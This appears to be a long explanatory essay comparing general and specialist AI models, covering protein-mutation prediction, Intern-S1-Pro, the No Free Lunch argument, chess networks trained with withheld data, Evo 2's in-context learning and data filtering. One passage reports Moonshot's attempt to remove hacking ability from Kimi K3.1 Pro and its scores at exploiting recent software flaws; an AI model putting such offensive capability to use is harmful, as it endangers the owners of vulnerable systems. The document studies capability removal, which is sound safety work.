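Claude was built mainly for language and code, yet it does about as well as ESM2-650M, which is remarkable, although ESM2-650M is a small and fairly old specialist that sees only the protein's sequence. VenusREM also uses the protein's shape and its evolutionary relatives, so its lead over Claude may come from this extra information as well as from specialisation. PG-LLM's ranking can't separate the two. A fairer test would give Claude the same alignment and structure, in a form it could use, and measure how much of the gap remained.

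Extra inputs may not be essential either. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* (2026) notes that most of the best predictors add information about related proteins, structure or human populations to a protein language model. It disputes the view that sequence-only models are inherently limited, and describes a way to train them for high accuracy by distillation, in which a model learns from other models' predictions. If this works widely, the lack of an alignment of related protein sequences would be a weaker explanation for a general model's lower score.

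Specialists also take far less computation to train. Eris's network scored 0.390 on ProteinGym, close to Claude's result, after 40 hours of processor time. Anthropic doesn't publish how much computation it used to train Claude Opus 5, but it was certainly many thousands of times more. Very little of that was for ranking mutations, though, and someone who already uses Claude doesn't have to repeat the training.

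The comparison may also favour the general models because the assays are public and many come from published papers. Unlike a protein language model trained only on natural sequences, a general model may have been trained on text about the same proteins or even the same mutations. Some of Claude's score could therefore reflect what scientists had already written about the results, which would help less with a newly discovered protein.

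Averages also hide large differences between tasks. *PRIZM*, a paper on choosing predictors for protein engineering, points out that model rankings change dramatically on subsets of proteins or properties. A predictor that does well on stability may be a poor choice for binding. VenusREM's higher average therefore doesn't mean it would beat Claude on every protein.

Newer general models have improved on a related test, ProteinGym Hard, in which a model ranks a selection of variants. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports rank correlations, written as percentages, of 49.3% for Mythos 5.1, 47.7% for Opus 5, 37.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 35.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's earlier card for Opus 5 listed Opus 4.8 at 40.0%.

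Those figures are close to VenusREM's 0.523 but not comparable with it, because the selection of variants is different and Claude could write and run programs during the test. Anthropic blocked the installation of new software packages when it tested Opus 5, so the model presumably could not download a protein predictor. The test shows that general models are improving at this work, but without a specialist's score on the same selection, it doesn't show whether they have caught up with specialists.

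General models may have an advantage when some measurements already exist. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude receives sequences and laboratory results from a real protein engineering project and has to rank other sequences from the same project. The ranking methods that *PRIZM* calls zero-shot use no experimental data, so they can't adapt to a project this way without extra training or an additional method. Mythos 5.1 scored 49.3% on this test too, but Anthropic again gives no score for a specialist model.

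### Intern-S1-Pro and the biology specialist

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), Shanghai AI Laboratory's report on the model of the same name, found that a generalist beat a biology specialist. The model has a trillion weights and handles text, images and scientific measurements. Its developers compared it on 21 tasks with Biology-Instruction, a model specialised in DNA, RNA and proteins. They report that both models learned from the same underlying biological data.

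The generalist averaged 52.45 and the specialist 39.24. These are some of the results:

| Task | Specialist | Intern-S1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Protein fluorescence (how brightly a protein glows) | 2.57 | 78.14 |
| Enzyme function | 19.79 | 72.70 |
| Protein stability | 60.25 | 60.82 |
| Protein solubility | 63.02 | 67.60 |
| Whether an RNA and a protein interact | 74.26 | 58.51 |
| Family of a non-coding RNA | 63.09 | 34.50 |

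The specialist was ahead on four of the 21 tasks. Fluorescence and enzyme function account for almost half of the generalist's total lead, and without them the averages would be 50.0 for the generalist and 42.2 for the specialist. The specialist's score of 2.57 on fluorescence suggests that it had hardly learned the task. The large gap there may reflect a failure in the specialist's training more than the value of breadth.

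The comparison was also not matched. The developers attribute the gain to Intern-S1-Pro's larger size and stronger general reasoning, but they don't report the specialist's size or test the two causes separately. They had also rewritten the biological data in more fluent language for Intern-S1-Pro without changing its biological content, which could make a large difference to a language model's performance. Their general methods for scientific data include turning database entries into sentences, wording the same request in dozens of ways, and using another model to add reasoning steps to bare answers.

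Finding out what breadth contributed would take at least two more training runs, one that trains the specialist on the rewritten text and one that trains a specialist as large as Intern-S1-Pro. The second run would be extremely expensive.

Other results in the same report show how much the biological data mattered. Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 10.2 on these tasks, far below the specialist's 39.24, although both do better than Intern-S1-Pro on many general tests. Intern-S1-Pro beat the specialist after training on the specialist's data. The other two models presumably lacked that data, and their general ability evidently didn't make up for it.

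The developers also warn that mixing scientific and ordinary text directly can cause negative transfer, in which learning from one kind of data interferes with learning from the other. To reduce it, they put different instructions at the start of the scientific and general examples, which encouraged the model to treat them as separate settings while using the same weights for both.

### The case for specialisation

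Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv expect specialists to outperform generalists. They use AlphaFold as their main example, and argue that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry will probably be worse at proteins than one that folds only proteins. They support this with a theorem, an argument about limited resources and evidence of negative transfer.

David Wolpert and William Macready published the No Free Lunch theorem for search methods in 1997, and Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning. Goldfeder and colleagues summarise the theorem as meaning that no single method works best for every problem. More exactly, every method does equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem counts equally.

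For example, suppose that three variants of a protein can each work or fail, which allows 2³ = 8 possible patterns. A learning method is trained on data showing that the first two work, and has to predict the third. Two patterns fit the data, one in which the third variant works and one in which it fails. If all eight patterns are equally likely, either prediction has a 50% chance of being right, whatever method produced it.

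The theorem therefore applies to specialists as much as to generalists. A protein specialist's accuracy, averaged over every possible pattern, would also be no better than a coin toss. The specialist succeeds because real proteins obey physics and share ancestors, so most possible patterns never occur. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that a method needs assumptions that suit its problems. However, the same assumptions can suit many fields. Transformers, for example, work well on English, computer code and protein sequences.

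Goldfeder and colleagues first use the No Free Lunch theorem as an objection to definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that include every computable task, and it is a reasonable objection to those definitions. The theorem is much less relevant to a model meant for a few thousand tasks that people care about. Whether such a model loses to specialists depends on how much those tasks have in common, which the theorem doesn't address.

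Their argument from limited resources is more relevant. A developer who divides a fixed amount of energy among more tasks has less for each one, and with infinitely many tasks the share falls to zero. But this assumes that energy used on one task does nothing for the others. Longpre and colleagues found that the languages they studied each needed less text when they shared a network, though sharing saved little computation. Proteins and laundry presumably have far less in common than Spanish and Portuguese, so the argument is stronger for them.

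Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a shared structure can help one another, but warn of negative transfer between other tasks. Gato's poor Atari results support that warning. But the harm often shrank in larger networks, and SIMA beat its specialists at the same size, so negative transfer isn't a general reason to expect the specialist to win, and developers have to measure it in each case.

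AlphaFold shows that concentrating on one problem can work extremely well, but it doesn't show that training on other tasks too would have made it worse. Showing this would require someone to train a comparable network on the same alignments and structures together with unrelated tasks.

### Generalists that specialise internally

Goldfeder and colleagues do allow that a system that handles both proteins and laundry might match the protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each task to a different part of the network. Many large language models already do something like this. For each token, a small component called a router selects a few groups of weights, known as experts, and leaves the rest idle. Intern-S1-Pro uses about 22 billion of its trillion weights at a time.

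This exception makes the claim hard to refute. A generalist's loss to a specialist supports Goldfeder and colleagues, but they can also attribute a generalist's win to specialisation inside the network. Their claim is easier to test if it is narrowed to the prediction that a network which uses all its weights for every task will lose to a specialist of the same size when the tasks have little in common.

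This exception is a large one for someone deciding whether to build one model or many, because a single set of weights that handles proteins, law and conversation is still a generalist to its users, however it works internally. The experts in such a network needn't correspond to subjects such as biology or law, since the router learns which experts to use during training.

### Hassabis's objection

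Researchers also disagree about whether people are general. Goldfeder and colleagues say people are not, because they are good at the kinds of tasks that mattered in their evolution and tend not to notice the others. Magnus Carlsen is often considered the greatest chess player ever, but ordinary chess programs play far better, so Goldfeder and colleagues consider him good at chess only by human standards.

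Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean acting well in every computable environment. He considers brains general in the sense that, like a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with him.

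Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if a brain could in principle compute anything, it has limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. For example, ESM2-650M does roughly 650 million multiplications to process one amino acid. A person doing them by hand, at one per second, would need more than 20 years.

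The reply is convincing about what people can do in practice, but it doesn't settle whether broad AI models are a good idea. Hassabis only needs one system to be able to learn a very wide range of useful things, and a person who can learn plumbing, medicine and chess is some evidence that this is possible. A system could do this even if almost all mathematically possible tasks were beyond it, because hardly any of those tasks are useful.

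The two sides may want similar systems. Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. Such a system would have general capability, even if it became a specialist each time it adapted. They argue mainly against expecting one fixed model to be the best at everything, and much less against broad ability to learn.

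### General models that direct specialist tools

Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building the strongest specialists and combining them where necessary. Protein design already works partly like this, with a general model combining the specialists. Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests proteins, describes a division of labour in its account of a project with Anthropic. Generalist models interpret the goal and plan the work, specialist models predict structures and design proteins, and automated laboratories test the results.

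Minibinders are small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that specialised models had already made designing them much faster, but that experts still typically spent days or weeks running the models. In the new experiments, Claude ran the specialist tools itself and ranked its designs mainly by several structure predictors' confidence scores for binding between each design and its target protein.

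Claude produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*. When Claude worked on all the targets in a single session, 26.7% of Claude Mythos Preview's designs and 22.6% of Opus 4.8's succeeded. Many of the results were better than those from design competitions for the same targets.

Claude relied on a good deal of human expertise, following a protocol of about 16,000 words on how to run a design project, according to Anthropic's technical report. Comparing Claude with a fixed program that followed the same protocol and used the same specialist tools would show how much the general model added beyond saving experts' time. The fixed program might have done nearly as well, or it might have failed whenever something unexpected happened.

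General models can also do some design work without specialist predictors, though usually not from a single prompt. *Generalists vs. Specialists* tested them on artificial puzzles that imitate the constraints of designing biological sequences, which avoids the cost of laboratory work. The models performed poorly with prompting alone. A language model inside an optimisation procedure matched and sometimes beat a specialised solver, but the amount of computation it needed remained a drawback.

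## Chess and other skills whose training data were withheld

The protein comparisons test how well models do a specialist's work, not whether narrow training also produces ability elsewhere. Chess is a convenient place to begin with that second question, because programs have become extremely strong at chess by training on it alone.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by the same method, without studying any human games:

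1. A network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. A search program uses these numbers to explore possible continuations, which gives it better probabilities for the moves.
3. The program plays whole games against itself, choosing its moves by this search.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its own probabilities and estimates come closer to the search's probabilities and the actual results.

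For one position, the formula for the loss is

Loss = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) · log p(a)

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's estimate of it, π(a) is the search's probability for move a, and p(a) is the network's.

This formula isn't specific to one game, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights and with that game's rules built into the search. The chess network's input was an 8-by-8 board, so it couldn't take in a Go position. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM CHESS* that some chess engalines' designs have worked elsewhere, but the engines themselves can only play chess. AlphaZero's results, like MuZero's, can't show how learning Go would affect a network's chess.

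### Unfamiliar boards and familiar puzzles

For *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million weights on more than 500 million positions to copy the best moves found by Stockfish, a leading chess engine. They left out every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. When they tested the network on such positions, at least 97% of its moves were legal.

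The network also did fairly well at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. Its online rating was 1571, about the same as its 1550 in ordinary chess. It did less well against weakened versions of Stockfish, finishing fifth of six in a Chess960 tournament, compared with third in ordinary chess.

Horde was much harder for the network. In this variant, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. About 96% of the network's moves were legal, but it won only 107 of 500 games and finished last. Its knowledge of how pieces move carried over better than its strategy did, which makes sense because one side has a different aim.

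A much smaller network shows how narrow a strong specialist can be. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization*, trained KinGPT, a network with 25 million weights, only on chess positions paired with their best moves. Most of the pairs, about 13.3 million, came from online puzzles. KinGPT found a correct move in 84.6% of positions from a set of checkmate puzzles, compared with 27.9% for ChessGPT, a language model with 3 billion weights fine-tuned on chess games, puzzles and websites. With ten attempts per position, ChessGPT scored 58.7%.

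KinGPT also scored 70.3% on 20 types of puzzle, against 53.6% for C1-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights trained on puzzles and then with RL. This comparison is less exact because the two models were tested on different samples of puzzles. Both larger models had broad pretraining, which evidently didn't make up for whatever KinGPT gained from its millions of examples.

KinGPT can't hold a conversation or explain a move, since it has only learned to continue a written chess position with a move. Its ability may be narrow even within chess. Tang trained another version on about 55,000 positions from complete games played by Stockfish. It found a correct move in only 2.2% of the puzzle positions, and in most it didn't produce a legal move. That version was trained on less than a two-hundredth as many positions, so the result doesn't show whether the kind or the amount of data caused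 the poor performance.

Tang attributes the puzzle scores of KinGPT and the larger models mainly to pattern-matching, and warns against taking them as evidence of deeper understanding of chess. That explanation seems fair for KinGPT. But Mészáros and colleagues found that their network played legally on boards it had never seen, so at least some chess-only networks learn rules that apply beyond their training examples.

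### A formula for a missing skill

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) withheld the training data for one skill at a time to test how much of that skill a model can learn from data about other things. Their main example is check, when a player's king is under attack. The player must move the king to safety, capture the attacker or block the attack. About 7% of the positions in their chess data involved check.

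The researchers trained networks to predict the next move in online games, but left some or all of the replies to check out of the loss. The networks still received those moves as input, so they could follow the rest of the game, but weren't directly trained to predict them. The researchers then compared networks with the same background loss, the prediction error on everything except the excluded moves. This separates the effect of the missing training from differences in overall chess skill.

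Let f be the fraction of replies to check that remain in the loss. A network with f = 1 has full training and one with f = 0 has none for this skill. The odds of success at a position are the probability that the network gives to legal replies, divided by the probability it gives to moves that leave the king under attack. The researchers assume that the odds for any f lie on a straight line between the two extremes:

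odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0)

They then define τ, which they call corpus support, as the rest of the data's contribution to the skill, relative to what the skill's own training adds:

τ = odds(0) / (odds(1) − odds(0))

Putting this into the first equation gives odds(f)/odds(1) = (f + τ)/(1 + τ). The deficit, measured in log odds (or logits), is therefore

deficit = ln((f + τ)/(1 + τ))

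Early in the chess training, τ was about 0.15. If a tenth of the replies remain in the loss, the deficit at that stage is ln(0.25/1.15) = ln(0.217) = −1.53. Late in training, τ was about 0.014, and the same fraction gives a deficit of ln(0.114/1.014) = ln(0.112) = −2.19. The partly trained network has 22% of the fully trained network's odds at the early stage and 11% at the late one.

The deficit can widen without the partly trained network getting worse. The table gives an invented example for one position, in which the fully trained network's odds rise from 4:1 early in training to 50:1 late. The percentages are the chances of choosing a legal reply over a move that leaves the king under attack.

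| Stage | All replies in the loss | One tenth | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, τ = 0.15 | 80% | 47% | 34% |
| Late, τ = 0.014 | 98% | 85% | 41% |

All three networks improve, but the one with full training improves fastest. In the real experiments, τ fell for the same reason.

The formula applies to single positions. Marosi and Antal measured smaller deficits when they combined all their test positions, averaging −1.07 for their smaller networks with a tenth of the replies. Applying the formula to every position and combining the results gave −1.03. Across 15 such networks, the typical error was 0.039 logits, though they had not fitted the formula to any partly trained network. Ignoring τ raised the error to 0.92, so the prediction needed the contribution from the rest of the data.

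The formula was less accurate for skills in Othello, molecular notation and strings of brackets, with errors of up to 1.7 logits unless the researchers fitted extra constants. It was more accurate for recalling countries' capitals in language models with 7 billion weights, where the error was 0.14. The general pattern, that other data partly makes up for the missing training data, seems more reliable than the exact formula.

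### What a network can learn about check without training on it

Marosi and Antal examined a network with 64 million weights that had received no direct training on replies to check. Among the legal replies alone, the network rated the move actually played highest in 64% of positions. This was almost as good as a fully trained network, at 68%, and well above random choice, at 30%.

But it often failed to choose a legal reply. It gave 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal only if the king had not been in check, compared with 2% for the fully trained network. It had learned a good deal about which replies to check were best, but not that the rules forbid leaving the king in check.

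The replies still appeared in the network's training games, so it might have learned about them there. To rule this out, the researchers trained other networks only on games without any checks. These networks ranked the played reply first in 65% to 68% of cases, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained networks.

In another test, the researchers offered the networks the same two moves in pairs of positions, with only one move legal in the first position and only the other legal in the second. A network that always preferred the same move would fail on every pair. The smallest network trained without checks preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs and the largest in 78%, while fully trained networks did so in 93% to 97%. The networks' preferences therefore depended on the position.

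Ordinary chess positions contain much of the information needed for this. Even when not in check, players may not move the king onto an attacked square or expose it to attack by moving another piece. When the researchers also removed training on positions where these rules mattered, τ fell by 63%. Removing randomly chosen groups of positions reduced it by 33% or 19%, roughly in proportion to the number removed. The closely related positions had therefore contributed more than their number alone would explain.

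Even closely related skills didn't always help each other. The researchers took a small network that had trained without any checks and gave it 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which can't be blocked because knights jump over other pieces. On new knight checks, the probability of a legal reply rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, it fell from 39% to 35%, much as it did after the same amount of training on ordinary moves. Training on blocks raised it to 89%. The test was small, with one run for each kind of reply and only 92 blocking positions, but it suggests that the network had learned to answer one type of check rather than the general rule that it must answer every check.

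### Returning the missing data

The networks needed little training to learn the withheld skill later. Marosi and Antal put the replies to check back into the loss at different points in training and counted the tokens needed until the network gave legal moves 60% of its probability. Starting from the most advanced version of each network, this took 0.10% to 0.78% of the tokens needed from scratch. Including the preparatory steps that restarted training, which contained no replies to check, the range was 3.1% to 7.5%.

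A trained network might learn any new rule quickly, whether or not it fits what the network already knows. To test this, the researchers created a false rule by consistently swapping the labels of moves in the replies to check, so that one legal move always stood for another, unrelated one. The true and false rules were equally hard to learn for networks starting from random weights, but networks that already played chess needed between 2.4 and 16 times as many tokens to learn the false rule as the true one.

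The saving was therefore largely, but not entirely, specific to real chess. The most advanced small networks needed 11 to 13 times as many tokens to learn the false rule as the true one. Since they had learned the true rule with less than 0.8% of the tokens required from scratch, they would have needed at most about 10% for the false one. Some of the benefit probably came from starting with a network that had already learned to process chess positions, whatever the rule.

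The networks needed less and less training to add the skill as they improved at other things, even when their scores on the skill barely changed. A more extreme example comes from networks trained on molecular notation, where matching digits mark the two atoms that close a ring. Without training on the closing digits, one network gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. After two training steps with those digits restored, it gave 0.36. A model can therefore be close to acquiring a skill even when its score is very low, so the score is a poor guide to how long withholding the data will keep the model from learning the skill.

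The word "general" in the title of Marosi and Antal's paper refers to progress on the rest of the same body of data, which in the chess experiments means other chess moves. Marosi and Antal trained separate networks for chess, Othello and molecules, and did not test whether the chess network could learn Othello faster than a new one. Their results show that a model can fill gaps in its training data using related material around them. The results are not evidence that training on chess helps with law or French, because chess games contain almost nothing about either.

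In the formula, a skill with no support from the rest of the data has τ = 0. If it also has no training of its own, its predicted odds are zero. The experiments do not measure τ for skills so far outside the data, but a similar method could. Researchers could train a network only on chess, switch it to ordinary text and count the tokens it needed to learn a language skill. Comparing this count with the count for a network of the same size that started from random weights would show whether chess had helped.

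### Programming languages and medical text

Most language models have much more related material to draw on than a chess network does. Marosi and Antal filtered the training data of a model with 7 billion weights, cutting documents about the programming language Rust to 3% of their usual share. The filtered model predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, against 76% for an unfiltered model. On 212 Rust tasks, 18% of the filtered model's programs compiled, against 45% of the unfiltered model's. A program that compiles can be run, but it may not do what the task requires.

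The researchers then continued training the filtered model on the ordinary mixture of text. The model closed half the gap in predicting Rust terms after 9.4 million tokens, 2.1% of what the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. Closing nine tenths of the gap took 13% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach that level. After 500 million tokens, the share of programs that compiled had risen to 37%, close to the unfiltered model's 41%.

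The first of those percentages understates how much Rust the filtered model needed, since it had already read about 259,000 tokens of Rust that remained in its data. Counting these, it had read 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model had at the same accuracy. That is still considerably less, presumably because other programming languages share much of Rust's structure. The result comes from a single filtered model, but 11 of 12 smaller models that had trained without Rust, Chinese or astronomy also closed half the gap with only 1.9% to 7.5% of the domain text needed from scratch.

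A model can nevertheless do badly in a subject withheld from its training, even when it knows related subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical words and phrases from the pretraining text of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss in non-medical subjects apart from a slight drop in biology. In one answer, a filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

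Medical knowledge may be harder to infer from other training data than replies to check are, because it involves many separate facts. A chess network can infer much about a safe reply from how the pieces move, but a language model can't infer the usual dose of a drug from articles about physics. The models in the medical study were also small, and larger ones might infer more from neighbouring subjects.

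The filter had a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford estimate that an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model with one seven-thousandth of the training computation. Removing whole medical documents was much less effective, since an unfiltered model could match the result with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Models can still learn from medical phrases in documents about other subjects.

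Further training on medical text could restore the ability, and Marosi and Antal note that this took less than 0.2% as many tokens as the original pretraining. The share fell as the models grew. This is consistent with both the filter's large initial effect and the chess results, because a more advanced model is further behind a fully trained one in the withheld skill but needs less data to catch up.

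A model needs more training to gain a skill if the relevant data were withheld than if developers tried to remove the skill afterwards. With their largest model, Rathi and Radford needed about 13 times as many tokens to restore medical ability after filtering the training data as after unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lose a skill. In chess, Marosi and Antal found that networks not trained in the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as networks that had learned and then lost it.

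### Moonshot's attempt to reduce hacking ability

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general model with nearly 3 trillion weights. Because anyone would be able to download the weights, the company tried to make the model less useful for cyberattacks. It removed material useful for cyberattacks from the training text and RL tasks but kept general programming, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

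Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had up to three attempts to take control of the program, as described by Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. These are the scores reported by Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

| Model | Tasks solved |
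|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, with hacking material removed | 81% |
| A version of K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro gives the best measure of the filter's effect. Removing the material lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, doubling the share of unsolved tasks from 9.5% to 19%. The filtered version still solved 81% of the tasks, so it kept most of the ability.

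The rise from the predecessor's 33.3% has a different cause. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training after pretraining, including RL in hundreds of fields. When Moonshot removed the hacking material, the model still gained about 48 of the 57 points that the unfiltered version had gained over K3. General training in programming and other tasks may explain much of that gain, which would be consistent with the Rust and chess results.

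According to Maier, Moonshot removed the hacking data only during mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining, and during RL. K3 is therefore not a test of what a model could do without ever having trained on hacking. Its pretraining probably included plenty of text about computer security, and the later training may have made that knowledge more useful. Some relevant material may also have escaped the filter, since ordinary programming includes finding and fixing many of the same faults that attackers exploit.

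The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the released model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks used to test cyberattacks. Neither model completed the hardest network.

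## Models trained on DNA or cellular automata

Narrow training might produce a reusable ability, such as working out a new rule from a few examples, even though training on chess alone can't teach a network law or French. Researchers have looked for this ability in networks trained from scratch on data without language, so the networks can't have learned it from human writing.

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights. Given "cat, tac, dog, god, sun", for instance, a language model may continue with "nus". To do this, it must have learned during training some procedure for detecting how earlier items relate and applying that relation to later ones. Gato showed little of this ability, but large language models show much more, and many researchers have attributed it to special properties of human language.

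### Hidden rules written in DNA letters

In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) looked for in-context learning in Evo 2, a family of models trained on DNA sequences, and no text, to predict the next letter (A, C, G or T). They compared it with versions of the Qwen3 language models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The largest models they tested, Evo 2 with 40 billion weights and Qwen3 with 14 billion, were trained with broadly similar amounts of computation.

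Each task was a hidden rule that turns one string of eight bits (0s and 1s) into another. The 100 rules consisted of 30 basic operations, such as reversing the string, and 70 combinations of two operations. A model received between 1 and 128 examples and then had to give the exact output for a new input. In place of 0s and 1s, each trial used two randomly chosen DNA letters or digits, with a third separating the examples.

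One of the rules flips every bit and then sets the first four to 0. The table shows two examples of this rule, with the bits written as A and C in DNA and as 7 and 3 in digits.

| | Bits | For Evo 2 | For Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 01011100 | ACACCCAA | 73733377 |
| First output | 00000011 | AAAAAACC | 77777733 |
| Second input | 11010010 | CCACAACA | 33737737 |
| Second output | 00001101 | AAAACCAC | 77773373 |
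| New input | 01100110 | ACCAACCA | 73377337 |
| Correct answer | 00001001 | AAAACAAC | 77773773 |

With G separating the examples, Evo 2 would receive all this as one string, ACACCCAAAAAAAACCGCCACAACAAAAACCACGACCAACCA, and would have to continue it with AAAACAAC. Nothing marks where an input ends and its output begins. The first example also fits a rule that always gives 00000011, so a model needs more examples to tell the two rules apart.

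These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over all 100 rules:

| Model (weights) | 1 example | 8 examples | 32 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | 13.4 | 19.5 | 16.8 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 13.1 | 16.4 | 20.4 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 13.5 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 13.5 | 19.6 | 27.9 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 14.0 | 20.6 | 25.5 | 33.8 |
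| Evo 2 (1 billion) | 13.1 | 18.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Evo 2 (7 billion) | 14.5 | 22.6 | 29.8 | 41.0 |
| Evo 2 (40 billion) | 15.0 | 21.6 | 28.9 | 41.1 |

Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples doubled, though less smoothly for Qwen3. Larger Qwen3 models did better with 128 examples, but the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 was hardly better than the 7-billion-parameter version.

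The scores with one example are not evidence of learning. When the models had few examples, they often produced strings of all 0s or all 1s. About a quarter of the correct answers were such strings, so many of the models' early successes were probably lucky. With one example, Evo 2 did far worse than a simple method that always gives the most common output among the examples. The simple method didn't improve with more examples, and the largest Evo 2 model clearly outperformed it from 16 examples onwards.

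Even the best scores are modest given that 128 examples cover half of the 256 possible inputs. That many examples also allow a shortcut. If a rule depends on only four of the bits, 15 other inputs have the same output as the new one, and about half of them will be among the examples, so a model could copy the output of a similar input. The shortcut doesn't work for a rule that leaves the string unchanged or flips every bit, because every input then has a different output. The largest Evo 2 model was right in 62.5% of trials on both of those rules, far more often than if it had guessed among 256 strings.

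The largest Qwen3 model scored only 12.5% on leaving the string unchanged and 0% on flipping every bit. On the rule in the worked example, Evo 2 scored 87.5% and Qwen3 scored 25%. Qwen3 did better on rules that summarise the whole string. It led by 37.5 percentage points when the output was eight copies of the less common bit, and by a similar margin on two rules that depended on whether the number of 1s was odd. It also did better on some rules that shift the string by one place. Breslow and colleagues suggest that Evo 2 has difficulty with shifts because a shift of one letter can ruin a gene, so such changes rarely survive in DNA. But each model had only eight trials per rule, so the result of one trial changes a score by 12.5 percentage points.

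Evo 2's higher average doesn't show that it learns better than Qwen3. Evo 2's training data consisted of long sequences of the same few letters, while Qwen3's contained very few long sequences of repeated digits. Qwen3 could easily learn to leave a string unchanged when arrows and line breaks separated the examples. Its scores also rose sharply when the researchers used ordinary 0s and 1s, which were familiar from its training. Breslow and colleagues acknowledge that their format may favour Evo 2, and they present the result as proof that a DNA model can learn in context.

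The researchers also tested Evo 2 on real DNA. They gave it human sequences, with labels written as runs of a repeated letter, and had it classify a new sequence as a promoter or not. Promoters are stretches of DNA that help to start the reading of a gene. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The version with 7 billion weights scored 48.2% with one example, 63.6% with 16 and 68.6% with 256. When the researchers shuffled the labels of the 16 examples, accuracy fell to 50.2%, so the model must have been using the labels.

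### Why varied data might produce rule-learning

Breslow and colleagues think that in-context learning comes from large-scale prediction of data with many patterns, whether or not the data are language. Genomes are full of repeats and recurring short sequences. A network that detects a pattern early in a sequence can predict the rest of it better, so training rewards general procedures for finding patterns.

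In earlier experiments, small networks learned rules only when they were trained on enough tasks, which supports part of this explanation. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they mixed up the pixels with a random formula and reassigned the labels, so every 3 might be labelled 7. A transformer received a series of labelled images from one task and had to label the next.

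The network memorised its training tasks when there were few of them. When there were more, it used the examples to identify which of those tasks it was facing. It learned new tasks from their examples only when it had trained on at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks. After 99 examples, it was right 73.7% of the time on new tasks made from digits and 62.2% of the time on tasks made from pictures of clothes, which it had never trained on. It was right only 19.4% of the time on small colour photographs, where guessing would score 10%.

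Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found a similar threshold in a setting where they could calculate the best possible answers. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. An example consisted of another list, x, and a target y, which was w · x plus some random noise. A network that knows only its training tasks can do no better than a weighted average of them:

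ŵ = Σ_i q_i · w_i, with q_i proportional to exp(−E_i / (2σ²))

Here w_i is training task i, E_i is the sum of its squared errors on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. A network that can learn any task of this kind would use ridge regression instead, a standard method for fitting a line. With a single number in place of each list, its estimate is

ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

Suppose a network has trained only on y = 2x and y = 5x, the new rule is y = 3x, and σ² is 0.25. It receives four examples, all with x = 1 and y = 3. The squared errors add up to 4 for y = 2x and 16 for y = 5x, so the weights of these two rules are in the ratio exp(−8) to exp(−32), and the first method gives almost exactly 2. Ridge regression gives 12/4.25 = 2.82. With 20 such examples, ridge regression would give 2.96, while the first method would still give 2.

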